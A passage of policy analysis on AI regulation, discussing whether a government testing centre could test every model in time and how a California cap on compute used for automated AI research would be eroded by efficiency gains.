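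The agency would also need enough staff to test every model in time. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this problem with a proposed framework that includes mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would hold only for models that CAISI could test in time.

California's plan includes one limit that is easier to measure. According to Wiblin, the state could cap how much computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. Inspectors could check this against the company's records, and Anthropic has already begun to publish how it allocates its computing power. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency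 doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow four times as much research after two years, and the state would have to halve the cap every year to keep the amount of research constant.
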